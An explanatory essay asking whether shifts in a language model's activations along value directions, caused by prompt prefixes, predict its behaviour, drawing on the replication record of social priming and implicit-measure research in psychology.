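# Do Representation Shifts from Prompt Prefixes Predict Changes in Language Model Behaviour?

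## What is a representation shift, and what would it mean for it to predict behaviour?

A representation shift is a change in the internal state of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, caused by adding text to its input. Researchers measure the change along a direction that they have linked to a property such as kindness or toxicity. Here, the added text is a prefix, a sentence or two placed before a prompt, and researchers measure its effect by comparison with the same prompt on its own. For example, "Every person deserves care" might come before a question about lending money to a neighbour. If the prefix moves the internal state towards kindness, it seems natural to expect a kinder answer. Psychologists have long studied a similar idea in people, called priming, in which exposure to a cue is meant to influence a later, seemingly unrelated response. Testing whether the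 expectation holds for language models requires a precise definition of what moves and what would count as prediction.

### From text to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) briefly describes how they work. The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. A series of layers then rewrites these lists. The list at a given layer and token position is called an activation, and it typically contains several thousand numbers. After the last layer, the model turns the activation at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It draws one token, appends it to the text and starts again, so a 200-word answer takes a few hundred rounds.

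Attention is the part of each layer that carries information between positions, while the rest works on each position separately. In simplified form, the layer computes a query vector qᵢ for the token at position i, and a key vector kⱼ and a value vector uⱼ for each position j up to and including i. The dot product qᵢ·kⱼ (the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries) scores how relevant position j is to position i. A normalising step turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and the layer adds the weighted average of the value vectors to the activation at i. A prefix therefore alters the activations of the prompt that follows it, but the prompt does not affect the prefix's activations, because the average at each position excludes later positions.

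In the neighbour example, if the prompt ends in "Should I lend him the money?", the activation at "lend" may take in something from "care" at an early layer. At a later layer, the question mark, which is the last token, may draw on "care" directly and also on the already altered activation at "lend". Later tokens can access the contents of the added text only through attention, as Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) point out in *Steer Like the LLM*. The effect grows with depth. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) swapped one instruction for another in six models and compared the activations at the last prompt token. The difference grew almost steadily, from between 0.0001 and 0.01 on their measure in the early layers to between 0.1 and 1 at the top. Researchers often read the activation at this last token because the whole input has had a chance to reach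 it and the model produces the first token of the answer from it.

Any added text will shift the model's activations, so a shift is interesting only when it runs along a meaningful direction. In *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*, Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025) found that even random words placed before a text changed how well a simple classifier could read the text's sentiment or topic from the activations, sometimes for the better. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) used random text as a control for the worked examples that people often put before a question, and attributed between 14% and 79% of the resulting shift, depending on the model, to the added length alone.

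### Directions from contrasting examples

A value direction is a direction in activation space that is meant to track a value. Researchers learn it from texts that express the value and texts that lack or oppose it. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) used a typical method to find a direction for empathy in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. They had another model write five pairs of instructions, each with one calling for understanding and one for detachment, and 40 situations, such as a close friend losing a job. Llama responded to each situation under each instruction, producing 400 answers. A third model scored the empathy in each answer from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept those on the intended side of 50. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each answer, then over all the kept answers of each kind, and subtracted one average from the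 other to get the direction.

This is the difference of means. In the notation of Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, h(y) is the activation that a text y produces at the chosen layer, and there are N positive texts y⁺ and M negative texts y⁻:

v = (1/N) Σᵢ h(yᵢ⁺) − (1/M) Σⱼ h(yⱼ⁻)

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. If the positive texts averaged (5, 6) and the negative texts averaged (2, 2), the difference would be (3, 4), and dividing it by its length of 5 would give the unit direction d = (0.6, 0.8). Any one pair of texts differs in many accidental ways, which add noise to the direction. Earlier work had subtracted the activations of a single pair of prompts, but *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) averaged over hundreds of pairs to reduce that noise.

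The other common method trains a logistic probe, a simple classifier that assigns each activation a probability of coming from a positive text. The probability is σ(w·h), where w is a list of weights and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With K = N + M examples, and a label cₖ that is 1 for a positive text and 0 for a negative one, the direction is the set of weights that fits the labels best:

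v = argmin over w of −(1/K) Σₖ [cₖ log σ(w·h(yₖ)) + (1 − cₖ) log(1 − σ(w·h(yₖ)))]

The two methods can produce different directions. A difference of means depends only on the centres of the two sets of activations, not on their spread. A probe gives little weight to a coordinate in which both sets are widely spread and overlap, even if their centres are far apart. The resulting vectors can also differ greatly in scale. On two of their three models, Fan and colleagues needed a multiplier roughly 20 times larger for the probe's vector than for the difference of means to get comparable effects. Rescaling every vector to unit length removes the part of such gaps that comes from vector length.

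Neither method can separate the intended value from other features the examples share. If the kind texts are also longer or more cheerful than the unkind ones, the direction will reflect length or cheerfulness too, and the label "kindness" will be partly wrong.

### Two ways to measure the shift

Write h(x) for the activation at the last token of a prompt x, and h(p + x) for the activation at the same token when the prefix p comes first. The projection of a state on the unit direction d is the dot product h·d, the distance that the state reaches along d. The cosine divides this by the length of the state, cos(h, d) = h·d / |h|, and so measures only how closely the state points the same way as d, on a scale from −1 to 1. Each yields a shift, which researchers usually average over a set of prompts:

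shift in projection = h(p + x)·d − h(x)·d

shift in cosine = cos(h(p + x), d) − cos(h(x), d)

Suppose d = (0.6, 0.8) and the prompt alone produces the state (2, 1). The state's projection onto d is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. Its length is √5, about 2.236, so its cosine with d is 2.0/2.236 = 0.894. Three imaginary prefixes move the state as follows.

| State with prefix | Projection | Shift in projection | Cosine | Shift in cosine |
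|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2.8 | +0.8 | 0.990 | +0.096 |
| (4, 2) | 4.0 | +2.0 | 0.894 | 0 |
| (5, 1) | 3.8 | +1.8 | 0.745 | −0.149 |

The move to (2, 2) counts as a shift towards kindness on both measures. The move to (4, 2) doubles the projection only because the state doubles in length; its direction is unchanged, so the cosine is too. The move to (5, 1) raises the projection but lowers the cosine, because the state extends further along d while turning away from it. Reporting that a prefix "moved the model towards kindness" therefore means little without naming the measure. Most transformers rescale activations to a standard size before each layer works on them, which is a reason to use the cosine. According to *i built a public arena where people attack a pro human*, the maker of a public contest for prefixes chose the cosine so that lengthening the activation alone would earn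 no points. The projection has the advantage of matching the arithmetic of steering.

### Moving the state without text

Steering edits the model's activations without changing the text. While the model generates, a researcher adds a multiple of a direction v to the activation h at a chosen layer, so that h becomes h + αv. If v is the unit direction d, the projection onto d at that layer rises by α. For example, with d = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 1, the state (2, 1) becomes (2.6, 1.8), and its projection rises from 2.0 to 3.0.

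A prefix never moves the state along d alone. In the last row of the table, the state moves a distance of 3, with 1.8 along d and 2.4 at right angles to it, and a real model has thousands of directions at right angles to d. The movement also varies across tokens. Ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token, but Heyman and Vandeputte found that instructions that made Llama-3.2-3B sycophantic changed its activations strongly at some token positions and hardly at all at others.

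Mishra and colleagues prove that a steered state almost surely matches no state that any prompt can produce. The intuition is that prompts can be listed one by one, so the states they produce are isolated points in a continuous space, and adding a vector to one such point will practically never land on another. The theorem rules out only exact matches, so a prompt might still come close. Prompting and steering can also have similar effects on output. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat examples in the prompt and steering as two ways of raising the odds of the same answer, and their formula predicted the model's answer probabilities on held-out data with a correlation of 0.98. A successful steering experiment therefore shows that movement along a direction can change behaviour, but not that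 a given prefix changes behaviour in that way.

### Three claims that sound alike

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about whether to give away or keep a sum of money, and it chooses to give the money away in 40 of them. A researcher has ten prefixes that raise the projection on a kindness direction by 0.2 to 2.0. Saying that the shift "predicts behaviour" could then mean any of three things.

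One claim is that prefixes that shift the state also change behaviour on average. This average effect is not guaranteed, because the count might stay at 40 if the choice depends on other directions. Now suppose all ten prefixes raise the count to 50. There is then clearly an average effect, but the size of the shift doesn't help predict the size of the change in behaviour, because a shift of 0.2 comes with as many extra gifts as a shift of 2.0. This could happen if any mention of other people were enough to change ten close decisions.

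Dose-response is the stronger claim that larger shifts go with larger changes. Studies of other tasks illustrate how this claim could fail. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* tested whether models whose states move more perform worse, and found a weak correlation in the opposite direction (r = +0.20). In *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (2026), prompts containing only test assertions moved the state further than other prompts did, while removing the written task description made the programs less correct. Neither study measured movement along a value direction, so their results apply to the size of shifts in general, not to shifts towards kindness.

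Even a perfect dose-response relationship would not show that the shift causes the change in behaviour. Suppose the ten prefixes contain from one to ten sentences telling the model to give, and each sentence adds 0.2 to the shift and two gifts to the count, up to 60. The model may still be following the instruction through a different direction, while the talk about giving also happens to move the representation towards kindness. To test this, the researcher can keep the longest prefix and cancel the shift along d. If the count stays at 60, the shift did not produce the change.

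Mediation is the claim that the prefix changes behaviour through the measured shift. If the whole effect went through the shift, cancelling the shift would return the count to 40. A fall to 48 would mean that the shift accounted for 12 of the 20 extra gifts and other routes for the remaining 8. Other routes are plausible because the prefix stays in the input while the model writes, so each new token can draw on it directly through attention, bypassing the activation measured at the end of the prompt. Cheng and Kriegeskorte induce a shift instead of cancelling one. They run a model under one instruction, replace the activation at the last input token of a single layer with an estimate of what a second instruction would have produced there, and check whether the output comes to resemble that of the second instruction.

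Mediation does not imply a dose-response relationship, in which larger shifts produce larger changes in behaviour. If the smallest shift already takes the model to 98 gifts out of 100, larger shifts can add at most two more. The correlation between shift size and number of gifts across prefixes will then be close to zero, even though every gift came about through the shift.

Researchers often establish one of these things, or less, but write as if they had established more. Karny and colleagues present their projections as predictions of how a chatbot will behave. To validate them, they had a model write instructions that expressed a trait at levels from 1 to 5. The requested level accounted for 73% to 90% of the variation in the projection for five traits, but only 34% for hallucination. This is evidence that the projection tracks what an instruction asks for, but it doesn't show whether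 the projection predicts what the chatbot then does. Steering along a direction also may not change behaviour, even if a probe can read information from it. In *Representation Without Control* (2026), a probe could tell from the activations whether a prompt described a gain or loss as realised, but steering along that direction did not change the model's appetite for risk.

### Why researchers want the link

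Predicting behaviour from the shift is appealing largely because the shift takes less work to measure. A model can give many different answers to the same prompt, so measuring behaviour means generating a sample of answers and having a person or another model judge each one. With 100 prefixes, 50 prompts and 20 answers for each combination, that means generating and judging 100,000 answers. Measuring the shift requires no judge and only one forward pass (a single run of the input through the layers) for each of the 5,000 combinations and each of the 50 bare prompts.

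The difference is larger for rare behaviour, since a model that does something harmful once in 10,000 answers will usually look harmless in a sample of 20. He and Jiralerspong (2026) add in *Context-Answer Metamodels* that sampling gives no warning before the behaviour occurs. They trained predictors on up to 500,000 prompts to forecast the average activation of a model's answers from the prompt's activations alone, and the forecasts kept some of the signal that identifies deceptive answers or answers about self-harm. Fan and colleagues similarly reduced the amount of text needed. By examining only the first few tokens of steered answers, they found workable steering strengths about 98% as often as an exhaustive search did, while generating roughly 11% as many tokens.

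The claim that needs to hold depends on how the shift is used. Picking the ten most influential prefixes from a thousand requires dose-response but not mediation, as long as new prefixes resemble those already tested. Mediation matters once people write prefixes to score well on the shift. If the score was only correlated with the behaviour in the earlier prefixes, they can raise it without changing the behaviour.

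## What happened when famous priming experiments were repeated?

Psychologists inferred changes in behaviour from changes inside the mind long before anyone measured activations in a language model. In the 1970s they showed that people who have just read "doctor" recognise "nurse" faster than an unrelated word. This effect is called semantic priming, and the usual explanation is that one word makes related concepts in memory easier to reach. Social priming is the bolder claim that this easier access also changes what people do, so that reading about old age makes them act old. Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024) draw this distinction in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*. Semantic priming has replicated well, but most of the famous results on behaviour have not.

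### Old age and walking speed

Bargh, Chen and Burrows published the best-known experiment in 1996. They gave 30 New York University students a task described as a test of language proficiency. Each student turned 30 sets of five scrambled words into four-word sentences. Some students, chosen at random, got words linked to old age, such as "Florida", "bingo", "wrinkle" and "retired", but none that referred to slowness. The rest got neutral words such as "thirsty" and "clean". The experimenter then told each student where the lift was, and a colleague pretending to wait for a professor secretly timed the student's walk along 9.75 metres of corridor. Students who had seen the old-age words took 8.28 seconds on average, and the others took 7.30. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 30 new students, the averages were 8.20 and 7.23.

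Psychologists usually express such a gap as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals within a group vary. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. *Elderly Priming*, a critical history on the blog Replication Index, puts the two walking effects at 1.04 and 0.79, which are surprisingly large for a few words in a puzzle.

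Weaker results appeared within two years, but the papers did not present them as failures. In 1998 Dijksterhuis and colleagues compared old-age words with neutral ones in two studies and got effects of 0.25 and 0.29, neither statistically significant. (By the usual standard, a result is significant if chance alone would produce a gap at least that large less than 5% of the time.) Their main finding was that students who also judged a particular old person, the Dutch Queen Mother, walked faster. In 2002 Hull and colleagues found slowing only among self-conscious people. Later teams reported effects of 0.23, −0.05 and 0.70. Replication Index combined the 15 tests published by 2012, corrected for unpublished failures, and estimated the effect at 0.42, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.71. If that were the true effect, a study of 30 people would reach significance only about 20%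 of the time, and two such studies would both do so about 4% of the time.

Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, repeated the experiment in Brussels with 120 students, using infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch. Students given the old-age words took 6.27 seconds and those given neutral words took 6.39, a small, non-significant difference in the opposite direction to the original finding. In a second experiment, the team persuaded five experimenters that the old-age words would slow students down and five others that the words would speed them up. All ten could see which words each student had. When experimenters expected slowing, the sensors recorded 6.95 seconds after old-age words and 6.52 after neutral ones. When experimenters expected speed, the times were almost the same, at 6.07 and 6.01. Expectations also distorted the stopwatch times. Experimenters who expected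 speed timed students with old-age words at 5.80 seconds and the others at 6.43, a gap that did not appear in the sensor times.

The evidence that experimenters' expectations produced the 1996 result is thin. Doyen and colleagues wrote that the original paper reported no precaution to keep the experimenter from knowing which words each student received, but Bargh and colleagues state that the experimenter picked sealed packets at random and left the room during the task. The result about expectations also comes from only 25 students for each set of experimenters, fewer than in either of the original studies. The failure to find slowing among 120 students is better supported.

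Bargh objected that the Brussels task contained so many old-age words that students might have noticed them, and that Belgians might not associate age with slowness. The first objection is weak, because the 1996 paper lists 28 old-age words for its 30 items. The second may be right, although the Brussels team had surveyed 80 people to find suitable words. According to Replication Index, the team later ran another study to address Bargh's objections, and that failed too. FORRT's *Automaticity of social behavior*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists another failed attempt, by Pashler and colleagues in 2011.

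### Money

Experiments with money followed a similar pattern. According to *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming*, Vohs, Mead and Goode reported in 2006 that people reminded of money worked harder on difficult tasks and were less willing to help others. In one of their experiments, people reminded of money spent longer on a puzzle before asking for a hint. Rohrer and colleagues repeated it with 180 students in three groups. One group unscrambled sentences containing money words, another sat beside a pile of play money, and a control group did neither. Scientific American's *What’s Next for Psychology’s Embattled Field of Social Priming* reported in 2019 that the students with money cues behaved no differently from the controls. Eugene Caruso, who had found in 2013 that reminders of money increased support for free markets, told the magazine that larger tests had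 not robustly supported the effect.

A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, found an average money-priming effect of 0.31 across 246 results. Published and unpublished studies both showed an effect, but preregistered studies, in which researchers commit to a method and analysis before seeing the data, did not.

### Seventy close replications

The failures could reflect bad luck or sceptics' selective memory, so Mac Giolla and colleagues collected every replication they could find that named an original social priming experiment and tried to follow its method exactly. They found 70 replications of 49 original findings, with 30,372 participants compared with 3,087 in the original studies. Only 12 of the 70 (17%) produced a significant effect in the original direction, and 66 produced a smaller effect than the original. The average effect size was 0.72 in the originals and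 0.14 in the replications.

All 12 successes came from the 18 replications that included an author of the original study. None of the other 52 succeeded, and their average effect was 0.002, with a confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.03. If the true effect were 0.37, a replication with 126 people, the median in the review, would succeed slightly more than half the time. If there were no effect, one or two of the 52 would be expected to reach significance in the right direction by chance, and the probability that none would is about 27%. The independent teams' results are therefore consistent with a true effect of zero.

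Mac Giolla and colleagues find it hard to believe that the original researchers have a skill that the more than 160 researchers behind the independent attempts lack. Their data also count against this explanation. The successful replications had a median of 60 participants, against 132 for the failures, and only one of the 27 preregistered replications succeeded. A skilled researcher should still find the effect with a larger sample or an analysis chosen in advance, whereas small samples and freedom to choose the analysis make it easier to find an effect that isn't there.

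### How a small effect becomes a large one in print

Suppose that old-age words really do slow people down, but only by d = 0.2. Given how much walking times varied in the 1996 experiment, that is about a fifth of a second over the corridor. A study's power is its chance of getting a significant result when the effect is real, and researchers usually aim for 80%. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

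n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here 1.96 is the threshold for significance, in standard errors, and 0.84 is the extra margin that puts 80% of results beyond it. For d = 0.2, this gives 392 people per group. The exact calculation gives 394 per group, or 788 in all.

The 1996 experiment had about 15 people in each group, so a few naturally slow walkers in one group could shift its average. The standard error of d is about √(2/15) = 0.37, nearly twice the effect of 0.2. With 28 degrees of freedom (30 people minus two estimated averages), the difference must exceed 2.05 standard errors to be significant, so d must be at least 0.75. The true slowing of a fifth of a second would have to be measured as 0.7 seconds or more to be significant. A significant result from a study of this size therefore cannot be a roughly accurate estimate of an effect of 0.2.

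Suppose 1,000 teams each run the study. About 76 will find a significant slowing, with an average effect of about 0.94, and about six will find a significant speeding up. The other 900 or more will find no significant effect. If only the 76 publish, readers will see nothing but successes and an effect nearly five times its true size, even though every team may have measured honestly and reported its numbers correctly. A team that trusts the published figure will plan its replication with about 19 people per group and fail about nine times in ten.

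Some studies do go unpublished. The psychologist Matthew Lieberman mentioned in a 2012 blog post that his laboratory had failed to replicate the walking effect and had not published the result. Baumeister, Bushman and Tice (2023) defend much of the older research in *Multi-Site Replications in Social Psychology*, but they acknowledge that editors sometimes tell authors to drop the weaker studies from a manuscript.

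Flexible analysis also increases the number of significant results. A researcher who measures five unrelated outcomes, none of which the cue affects, has a 23% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level, because 1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23. Leaving out some participants, adding control variables or testing more people when the result falls just short raises that chance further. In 2011 three researchers used this flexibility to produce a significant result that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made people younger. They tried many analyses and reported the one that gave this result.

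### Why the meta-analysis disagrees

*Priming Behavior* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) concluded that priming is real, a very different verdict from that of the replication review. It pooled 862 effects from 351 studies that compared a prime, the cue people see, with a neutral control, and found an average effect of 0.37. Pooling so many people removes most of the random error but does not correct for selection. In the example above, averaging the 76 published studies would give a wrong estimate of 0.94 with a narrow confidence interval.

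The researchers knew this and tried several corrections, some of which are shown below. In the selection models, "severe" means that unfavourable results are much less likely to appear than favourable ones.

| Correction | How it works | Adjusted d |
|---|---|---|
| None | Average of the reported effects | 0.37 |
| PEESE | Extrapolates to a study with no sampling error, using each study's squared standard error | 0.29 |
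| Severe two-tailed selection | Assumes that results in either direction appear if they are significant | 0.27 |
| PET | Extrapolates in the same way, using the standard error itself | 0.15 |
| Severe one-tailed selection | Assumes that only significant results in the predicted direction appear freely | 0.03 |

Most of the dispute is about which row to believe. The two selection models treat the shortage of significant results in the wrong direction differently. The two-tailed model assumes that such results are as publishable as any other significant result, so their scarcity means that they seldom occurred, which is a sign of a real effect. The other model assumes that researchers or journals tend to hold them back, in which case we can infer little from their scarcity. Dai and colleagues prefer the two-tailed model because the effects in their data range from negative to positive. But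 most priming studies set out to confirm a prediction in one direction, so results that contradicted the prediction may well have been harder to publish.

Their best evidence comes from another test, which estimates how strongly publication would have to favour significant results to explain the effect away. The average effect stayed above zero even on the assumption that significant results were 10,000 times more likely to be published than others. At that level the significant results get almost no weight, so the non-significant ones must average in the predicted direction by themselves. Missing studies alone can't easily explain this. Flexible analysis might, since a researcher who pushes a result towards significance but falls short still ends up with a positive estimate. Dai and colleagues checked for two warning signs of flexible analysis, the exclusion of participants and the addition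 of control variables, and found no larger effects where these were present.

Only three of the 224 reports in the meta-analysis mentioned preregistration. Replication Index's *Priming* (2026) gives their average effect as 0.02. Dai and colleagues reply that three reports are too few to overturn the rest, which is true of those three alone. But the 52 independent replications, which provide far more data, also show an effect close to zero. In those studies, researchers set out to repeat a known experiment and published what they found.

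The two results are compatible if some primes work and others do not. Replication Index criticises the meta-analysis for leaving out a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect of a new study should fall. The reported variances imply a standard deviation of about 0.40 for the true effects, so 95% of them would lie between about −0.4 and 1.2, and nearly one in five would be in the wrong direction. An average of 0.37 could then come from a few strong effects among many weak or absent ones. Some of the average may also reflect people knowingly acting on the prime, since 84% of the effects came from primes that people could consciously see, and only 38% came from studies that questioned participants closely about what they had noticed. The replications are therefore the better guide to the famous experiments. The meta-analysis supports the weaker claim that some cues affect some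 behaviour.

### The case for priming

Defenders of priming argue that a replication can copy a procedure without recreating its effect on the participants. Albarracin and Dai (2021), in *Priming Effects on Behavior and Priming Behavioral Concepts*, give an example from Albarracin's work on words such as "go" and "engage". Before measuring behaviour, Albarracin's team used a word-recognition task on students in Florida in 2006 to confirm that the words brought the idea of action to mind. A replication project 13 years later used a different check, which did not show that the words had activated the right idea. If they hadn't, the null result does not show whether an active idea changes behaviour. Similarly, if a prefix failed to move a model's projection, a null result would not show whether moving the projection changes behaviour.

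Baumeister and colleagues found such failed checks in quite a few multi-laboratory replications across social psychology. They suspect participants were often bored. Many of these projects discarded 20–40% of their data, often because people had failed attention checks. Researchers who each contribute a small part of a large project also have little reason to take care over it. Replications in which participants interacted with a live person succeeded more often.

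This could explain some of the failures but probably not all of them. Baumeister and colleagues count only one success among 17 multi-laboratory tests of priming, and they think that one is flawed. In some of the failures, checks showed that the prime had worked. In Brussels a live experimenter stayed in the room throughout the word task, and the students still walked at the same speed. Mac Giolla and colleagues add that a hidden condition would have had to cancel the effect in all 52 independent attempts. They concede that the findings chosen for replication were not a random sample and that sceptics may have picked fragile ones. Researchers could support the hidden-condition explanation by naming the condition in advance and showing that the effect depends on it. Esther Papies has moved in this direction. She reports that diet-related words on a menu lead to healthier choices only among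 people who already want to lose weight.

Another defence is that most famous priming studies compared different people, so natural differences between them added noise. Albarracin and Dai agree with Sherman and Rivers, two psychologists whose article they discuss, that this design and low power are more plausible reasons for the failures than anything about social behaviour. A within-person design tests each person both with and without the prime. If a person's two scores correlate at 0.8, detecting an effect of 0.2 with 80% power takes about 80 people, compared with 788 when the two conditions use different people. Antonia Hamilton has used the within-person design with brain scans. Scientific American reports that she found people behaved more helpfully after helpful words, though the effects were smaller than in the classic studies. Mac Giolla and colleagues' replication review left out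 within-person studies, most of which did not report the figures needed to calculate an effect size. A drawback of the within-person design is that people who go through both conditions are more likely to guess what the experiment is about.

Defenders also object to the label "social priming". Albarracin and Dai point out that it covers experiments with little in common, and that some, including the walking study, are not obviously social. They distinguish words that name a behaviour, such as "rude", from words for broad ideas, such as "God" or "money", which give no direct guidance on how to act. On this view, the failure to replicate the walking study is little evidence about whether, for instance, achievement words raise performance at work. Latham, Chen and colleagues (2023) defend an earlier finding of a moderate effect of this kind in *An updated meta-analysis of the primed goal-organizational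 behaviour relationship*. Latham says he has found for ten years that words about success help telephone marketers bring in more money.

The objection is fair, but it also weakens the defenders' best evidence. Nearly a third of the effects that Dai and colleagues pooled involved achievement, intelligence or efficacy, and the rest ranged over money, religion, sex and stereotypes. If these are separate phenomena, an average across them does not show that any particular one is real. Showing that requires independent teams to reproduce the effect of a specific prime on a specific behaviour. Brian Nosek, who has led several large replication projects, could not name an effect that meets this standard when Scientific American asked him.

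## Did stronger priming produce stronger effects, and does the comparison with language models hold?

If a cue changes what people do, more of the cue should usually change it more. Chance and selective reporting can easily produce a single difference between two groups, but they are less likely to produce a steady increase with dose, so a reliable increase would be good evidence for priming. Two heavily cited studies reported such an increase, one in judgements of hostility and the other in trivia scores. Large groups of laboratories have since repeated parts of both studies.

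### Hostile sentences

In 1979 Srull and Wyer predicted that the more hostile material people had just read, the more hostile they would find a person whose behaviour was ambiguous. Participants saw groups of four words and underlined three that made a sentence. From "hand break his nose" they could make "break his nose" or "break his hand". For some participants 80% of the sentences were hostile, and for others 20%. Everyone then read about a day in the life of Donald, who did things such as insist that a waitress replace dirty silverware, and rated him on traits such as "hostile" and "kind". They also rated the hostility of single acts, such as refusing to let a salesperson into the house.

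Both sets of ratings, on scales from 0 to 10, were about three points higher in the 80% group, but the groups were very small. The experiment also varied the number of sentences, the delay before the ratings and the version of the story, which split 96 participants into 24 groups of four. The comparison that later teams repeated, with 30 sentences and no delay, had eight people on each side. The original article may also contain a statistical error. In a similar study that Srull and Wyer published a year later, the standard deviations were about six times as large and the effect was much smaller.

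In *Registered Replication Report on Srull and Wyer (1979)*, McCarthy, Skowronski and colleagues (2018) repeated the comparison in 26 laboratories with 7,373 participants. Wyer vetted the method in advance, and the team renamed Donald "Ronald" so that participants would not think of Donald Trump. The main analysis used the 22 laboratories that had at least 100 usable participants in each group. People who had read 80% hostile sentences rated Ronald 0.08 points more hostile than people who had read 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.16. The 80% group rated the ambiguous acts 0.08 points less hostile, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.01.

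The difference for Ronald is statistically significant but tiny, at about d = 0.06. A study would need 4,362 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A 2004 meta-analysis of published studies estimated the effect of priming on impressions of people at 0.35, nearly six times as large. When McCarthy and colleagues added the four smaller laboratories, the estimates became +0.07 for Ronald and −0.10 for the acts, and both intervals now excluded zero. A team that measured only one of these outcomes could have reported a significant effect in either direction, depending on which one it measured.

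Two features of this replication might have hidden a real effect. First, participants worked through a long booklet in lecture halls, in groups of at least 50, whereas the original participants sat in a laboratory in groups of four to eight. Before the data came in, Wyer had pointed out that this might matter. Second, the 20% group also read six hostile sentences. If six are enough to bring hostility to mind, the other group's extra 18 might have had little further effect.

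A second project dealt with both problems. *A Multi-Site Collaborative Study of the Hostile Priming Effect* (McCarthy, Gervais and colleagues, 2021) reported results from 29 laboratories that tested people in quieter settings and compared 24 hostile sentences out of 30 with none. The laboratories ran one experiment with the shared materials and another with phrases and a story that each had written and tested on its own pool of participants. The effect was 0.09 with the shared materials (interval −0.04 to 0.22) and 0.06 with the local ones (−0.04 to 0.15). Neither differs significantly from zero, and both are significantly smaller than 0.35.

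The data were good enough to detect known effects. Men reported being about 8 centimetres taller than women, and people who called reading a hobby reported reading more books. But the team dropped about a third of participants, and more from the hostile group than from the neutral one (38% against 30% with the shared materials), so the remaining groups may not have been perfectly comparable. The team also didn't check during the experiment whether the sentences had made hostility come to mind more easily, as Albarracin and Dai ask researchers to do. The result is still strong evidence that this cue does not noticeably change this judgement.

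### Professors and hooligans

Dijksterhuis and van Knippenberg reported in 1998 that thinking about professors improved people's trivia scores, and that longer priming improved them more. In their best-known comparison, people primed with "professor" got 55.6% of the questions right, compared with 42.5% for people primed with "soccer hooligan".

O'Donnell, Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report*, had students write for five minutes as if they were a typical professor or a typical hooligan, and then answer 30 trivia questions. Forty laboratories took part, and 23 recruited enough men and women to meet the preregistered requirements. Among the 4,493 participants in those 23 laboratories, the professor group scored 0.14 percentage points higher (interval −0.71 to 1.00), or about one extra correct answer for every 24 people. Before the project began, the original researchers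 had rerun their study twice and found an effect of 2 to 3 points that came entirely from men. The replication found an effect of 0.01 points for men and 0.02 for women. The interval excluded zero in only two of the 23 laboratories, and in both the hooligan group scored higher.

All participants in the replication wrote for five minutes, so the replication could not show whether longer priming works better. But if five minutes of writing as a professor has no effect, there is little reason to trust the report that a longer session has a larger effect.

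The most favourable evidence comes from people who saw no connection between the two tasks. Nearly 63% of participants said there could be one. Among the rest, the professor group scored 2.07 points higher (0.57 to 3.57), close to what the original researchers had found in their reruns. But O'Donnell and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and when they extended it to all 40 laboratories, the effect fell to 1.24 points, with an interval that included zero. They also asked about the connection after the quiz, so a participant's prime or score could have influenced the answer. If so, dropping the suspicious participants undid some of the random assignment. A small effect on unsuspecting people remains possible, but it would be a fraction of the original 13 points.

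### When the inner measure moves and behaviour does not

Semantic priming has replicated more reliably, perhaps because its outcome, recognising a related word, is close to the cue. For the cue "professor" to improve a trivia score, it has to bring an idea to mind, the idea has to change how the person approaches the quiz, and the new approach has to produce more correct answers. Any of these steps can fail, and even if each works a little, the final effect may be very small.

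Research on implicit measures examines both the inner step and the outer one. An implicit measure estimates a mental association from how people perform a task, without asking them about it directly. If people sort the word "good" faster after seeing "flower" than after a neutral word, that suggests they associate flowers with goodness. Many psychologists hoped to reduce discrimination or addiction by changing such associations. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai et al., 2019) pooled 492 studies with 87,418 participants to see whether this works.

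The procedures changed the implicit measures modestly. Those that tried to weaken an association directly lowered the measure of it by 0.23 standard deviations on average, and those that gave people a goal, such as avoiding bias, lowered it by 0.29. In the studies that included a behavioural task, such as choosing how close to sit to a Black person, directly weakening the association changed behaviour by only 0.10. The one sizeable effect on behaviour, 0.39, came from six procedures that made people feel threatened, and these changed the implicit measures by only 0.05.

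Forscher and colleagues also tested mediation in the 63 samples with enough data. They estimated how much each procedure changed the implicit measure and how closely that measure tracked behaviour after accounting for the procedure, then multiplied the two estimates. None of the resulting indirect effects differed significantly from zero.

This comparison maps closely onto experiments with prefixes, where the procedure corresponds to the prefix, the implicit measure to the projection on a value direction, and the behavioural task to the model's answers. A procedure can reliably move the implicit measure and leave behaviour almost unchanged, so a clear representation shift is not enough reason to expect different answers. The threat studies suggest that a prefix may also change the answers by another route while barely moving the projection.

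The inner step may still influence behaviour, even though the studies found no mediation. The correlation between implicit measures and behaviour across these studies was only 0.09. If that correlation were entirely causal, a procedure that moved the implicit measure by 0.25 standard deviations would move behaviour by 0.25 × 0.09, or about 0.02 standard deviations, and a study would need roughly 31,000 people in each group to detect that reliably. The data are therefore consistent with either a very weak link or none. Implicit measures are also noisy, which makes any link look weaker than it is. Most of the studies used a single session and concerned relations between social groups.

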